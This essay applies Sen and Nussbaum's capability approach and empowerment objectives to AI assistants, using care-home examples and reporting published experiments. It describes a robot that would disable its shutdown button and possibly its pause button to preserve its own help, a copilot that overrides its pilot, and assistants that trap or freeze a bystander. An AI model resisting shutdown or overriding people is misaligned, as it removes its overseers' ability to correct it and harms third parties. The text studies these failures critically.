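An inspector can find out whether a resident with advanced dementia is able to go into the garden, see her family or turn down a bath, even if she can't explain what her drugs are for. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think policymakers should ask this kind of question about welfare in general. Their capability approach gives more weight to the real opportunities people have than to how satisfied they feel or what they own.

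### Doing something and being able to do it

Sen uses the word "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as eating well, having friends or being healthy. A person's capabilities are the functionings they could achieve if they chose to. Sen's best-known example compares two people who eat equally little. One is fasting for religious reasons and could eat at any time, while the other is starving in a famine. Only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished. A government that looked only at how much people ate would treat the two alike, and might force-feed both.

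Under this approach, learning to like confinement also doesn't raise a person's score. A woman who has come to like the room she is locked in still scores low, because she can't leave it. A neighbour who has a key but chooses to stay in all day scores much higher, although both women spend their time the same way.

A capability objective counts sedation, permanent stimulation and early death as losses, without needing a separate rule against each, because all three reduce what a person is able to do. A sedated resident can't talk to her daughter, someone constantly stimulated by an electrode can't do much else, and death ends every capability.

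If a person can turn off the stimulation whenever she likes, she keeps her other options and gains a new one, so a capability objective has no reason to take the device away. But a device that left her craving the next pulse would in practice take away her ability to stop, even with the switch in her hand.

None of this refutes the hedonist, who values options only for the pleasure they bring.

### Who chooses the list

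Somebody has to decide which capabilities count, and Nussbaum proposes ten, including living a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She thinks governments owe every citizen a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. Under this rule, a care home couldn't compensate for locking residents in by serving them excellent food.

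Sen refuses to write a universal list of capabilities. He thinks people should choose the relevant ones through public discussion, for the purpose at hand, since the capabilities that matter most may differ between a famine and a care home.

Critics can call Nussbaum's list elitist, as they do objective-list theories of wellbeing. She replies that it guarantees opportunities and doesn't tell adults how to use them, so someone who thinks play is a waste of time needn't play. She also treats the list as open to revision. Sen's method avoids imposing one philosopher's list, but it is easier to abuse, because a care home's owners would probably prefer a list of things their residents can already do. Sen's method also leaves the designer of an optimiser to choose the objective, though it gives them a procedure for doing so.

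### Capability questionnaires in health care

Health economists have turned Sen's idea into a family of questionnaires called ICECAP. The adult version, ICECAP-A, has five questions about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each with four levels. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that its developers used qualitative research in Britain to find out which capabilities people value, which is closer to Sen's method than to Nussbaum's. The version for older people, ICECAP-O, covers attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control.

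Researchers convert ICECAP-A answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). They can use these scores in economic evaluations, much as they use QALY weights. *An analysis of the complementarity of ICECAP-A and EQ-5D-3 L* compares the scores with EQ-5D results in people with knee pain.

Because the scale has no negative values, an extra year of life can't count as a loss to the patient. Ten more years would count as a gain for Alice, whose survival lowered the QALY total. If she reported the lowest level on all five questions, they would count as zero. But the carer trap would remain, because a relative's loss could still outweigh Alice's gain.

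ICECAP and EQ-5D scores are only moderately related. *Adaptation and assessments of the Chinese version of the ICECAP-A measurement* reports a correlation of 0.45 and cites 0.49 from an earlier study. Among people with depression in four countries, questions specific to depression explained ICECAP-A scores more fully than they explained EQ-5D scores, according to *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression*. That study surveyed people only once, so it can't show which questionnaire is better at detecting the benefit of a treatment.

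The two measures can therefore rank treatments differently. In an invented example, a year of better pain relief raises a resident's EQ-5D score by 0.20 and her ICECAP score by 0.05. A year of lifts to see her friends costs the same, but raises her EQ-5D score by 0.04 and her ICECAP score by 0.15. A service would buy the pain relief if it maximised QALYs and the lifts if it maximised capability.

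The choice of ICECAP questionnaire can matter too. *Measuring capability wellbeing in adults at different stages of life* had kidney patients complete both versions and found an average difference of 0.07 between their two scores. An earlier survey found a gap of about that size between people who were housebound and people who weren't. A constant difference would cancel out when researchers measured a patient's improvement, but the difference may not be constant. Even so, NICE encourages using ICECAP to judge social care, as *Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments* notes.

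Such surveys may also record functionings instead of capabilities. The questions ask what people are able to do, but a resident who never sees her friends may answer that she can't have friendship, whether the home bans visitors or she prefers to be alone. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* suggests that capabilities may be inherently harder than health to assess objectively, which might partly explain why British respondents who repeated both questionnaires answered ICECAP-A less consistently than EQ-5D. The paper's Dutch study found no such difference in the overall scores.

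Sen accepts that researchers often have to make do with data on functionings, and suggests describing them in more detail. "Fasting" then differs from "going hungry" because it includes having had the choice to eat. Nussbaum doubts that measurement has to produce a number. A court can decide whether someone has freedom of speech by examining the law and the facts, and an inspector can likewise check whether a door opens. This check is harder to corrupt than a questionnaire, but it doesn't produce a total that an optimiser could maximise.

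### Empowerment as a count of reachable states

Machine-learning researchers have a related measure, called empowerment, that needs neither a list nor a questionnaire. It measures how prepared an agent is by how much influence its actions can have on its later states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew than not. Most people would, even with no bottle to open, because it is useful to be prepared.

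Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that can pass from the agent's actions to the state that follows them:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, or how much someone would learn about the resulting state from knowing the actions, in bits. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out. In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

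Suppose a care home has nine rooms in a three-by-three square, with a door between each pair of neighbouring rooms. In one move, a resident can go to a neighbouring room or stay where she is.

| Resident's situation | Rooms within one move | Empowerment, one move (bits) | Rooms within two moves | Empowerment, two moves (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre room | 5 | 2.32 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Middle of one side | 4 | 2.00 | 7 | 2.81 |
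| Corner room | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Corner room, one door locked | 2 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Corner room, both doors locked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre room, sedated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlocking a door raises her empowerment wherever she wants to go, and sedating her lowers it as much as locking her in. Counting the rooms she could end up in isn't enough to measure empowerment when chance plays a part. If a porter ignored her requests and wheeled her to a random room, she might end up in any of the nine, but her empowerment would be zero because her choices would make no difference.

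### Assistants that try to widen people's options

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to work out what she wants, which was the hardest part of building one on her preferences. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) ran an early test in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. When it treated every space as a possible goal and tried to infer the right one, the person succeeded in only half of the trials, because the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. When it maximised her empowerment, she always succeeded. But she also succeeded every time when the assistant chose between only two possible goals, one of them correct, and she arrived in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when it maximised her empowerment.

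Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17 to 33 percent. When they gave this measure too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which keeps the craft easy to control, instead of landing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, a simulated human partner and the paper's assistant scored 91 together, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random. The paper also proved that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a person's average expected reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals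 are spread evenly over every state of the world and that the person could eventually reach any of those states.

Researchers have extended the idea to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in only the text it can predict with enough confidence and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising them for short-term satisfaction may instead favour behaviour that undermines people's power over their own lives.

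### Measuring power by the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that is closer to Sen's idea, because it counts goals a person might have instead of states. If V is her chance of attaining a particular goal when she tries, then

power = log₂ (sum of V² over all possible goals)

Squaring V gives more weight to goals a resident can reliably achieve. A resident who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses that share no outcomes, she can achieve any of four goals with probability ½. The squares then sum to 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

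The measure was tested in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. In all five training runs, a robot that knew nothing about the goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

The measure also allows for human error. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a robot that chooses how many options to offer stops adding them when the extra choice would confuse people more than help them. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

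### Options nobody wants

Neither empowerment nor the sum of goals measures whether an option is worth having. Suppose one home lets a resident choose only among 16 breakfast cereals, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment, while another lets her choose only whether to visit her daughter, which gives her 1 bit. An optimiser could score very well by filling her life with trivial choices, which is itself a degenerate solution. Sen similarly objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because three dreadful options offer less freedom than three good ones. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that the action sequences behind a high empowerment value may include many that lead to bad outcomes.

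*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of states is finite and people's goals are equally likely to point in any direction, a highly empowered state guarantees some ability to adapt to whatever goal comes up. If their goals favour some directions over others, an empowered state may not help them. Real goals are uneven in this way, since far more people want to see their daughters than want a sixteenth cereal to choose from.

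An objective could weight options by how much people value them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could learn which goals are likely and count those more heavily. But the robot would then again face the difficulty of inferring people's preferences and have an incentive to change them. Weighting by a list such as Nussbaum's avoids that incentive, but such lists are hard to compile, which is partly why Heitzig and Potham chose their measure.

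### Choices that close off other choices

Many of the best things people do reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel so freely, and say that an assistant shouldn't stand in the way. A resident who gives her savings to her granddaughter or refuses an operation also has fewer options the next year. An assistant that kept maximising people's options would have a reason to obstruct such choices, like the copilot that wouldn't let its pilot land. Measuring capabilities every year creates the same incentive, even though Sen and Nussbaum value options because people can use them.

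Heitzig and Potham's robot has some reason to let people go ahead, because a goal counts towards someone's power only if she can attain it. The robot asks for confirmation and then obeys. In one example, where a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, it acts after an order and one confirmation. Asking for one confirmation seems sensible when the order is to send a gift to a granddaughter.

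The robot is less accommodating when it expects a choice to leave people with much less power later. It provides the means of self-harm only if it thinks the person will probably not use them. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently deprive them of its help. If it thought its help was valuable enough, it might disable the pause button as well. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behavior is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase human power by its own measure. But one of the main reasons people would need to switch the robot off is that this measure is wrong.

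### One person's gain and another's loss

The experiments with one person don't test how the assistant affects anyone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to grids like Du and colleagues'. The assistant maximised only the options of the user, who began trapped in a corner. The user and the bystander could both reach their goals without competing. Yang and colleagues tried four versions of the objective, including an estimate of empowerment and a count of reachable states.

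In one layout, all four produced an assistant that freed the user by pushing a box into a corridor, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four turns and learned to do so more and more often. The objective neither rewarded nor penalized harm to the bystander.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the corridor layout by moving the key and the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. We can't infer from this how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, because they designed the layout around a narrow corridor. But real care homes also have corridors, and a single lift or night nurse can be a bottleneck too.

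Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely fixed the problem. The assistant now increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. Some of that loss may be fair because she shares the building with others, though the person who bought the assistant might disagree.

An objective that counts everyone needs a rule for combining their power into one score. Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last remaining choice, so their robot's score falls steeply as anyone's power approaches zero. In the simplest version, someone with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W) to the score. The table applies this rule to a home with three residents.

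| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Each resident has two options (1 bit) | −1.5 |
| One loses her last choice, another gains any amount | below −1.5 |
| One loses her last choice, the other two gain eight options each (3 bits) | −1.25 |
| One dies but still counts, with 0 bits | −2 |
| One dies and no longer counts | −1 |

Under this rule, taking away one resident's last choice can't be worthwhile if only one other resident gains, but it can be if two do. A stronger version of the rule raises that minimum from two to eight. Neither version is a hard limit, because each can permit the loss when enough others gain.

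The last two rows show how changing who is counted could raise the score. Every living person contributes a negative number, so removing someone from the list always raises the total. A robot that stopped counting people once they died would have a reason to prefer fewer people, much as Smart's ruler did, and to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by fixing the set of people in their model in advance. They expect questions about population and about who counts as human to arise when anyone applies the measure on a large scale.

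### The path still doesn't count

A capability objective still judges only outcomes. It measures people's opportunities instead of their pleasure or satisfaction, but gives no weight to how they came to have those opportunities. If staff hide a drug in a resident's food and it restores her ability to walk, her capabilities rise as much as if she had agreed to take it. Because this drug adds to her options, the objective favours giving it secretly, even though it counted against secretly sedating her.

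Nussbaum could answer that the deception violates the resident's bodily integrity, which is on her list, and that mobility can't make up for it. But if bodily integrity means being able to refuse in future, the resident may still have it after the staff stop. If it means that nobody has ever drugged her without consent, the objective no longer judges only outcomes, because it also depends on how they came about. Sen concedes that capability describes only the opportunities that freedom gives people, not the fairness of the process by which things happen to them.

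London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the capability approach to AI with this limit in mind. They hold that a system gives people meaningful benefit when it improves their ability to advance their life plans while upholding their fundamental rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. On their account, the staff who hid the drug wronged the resident, even if she can now walk to the garden.
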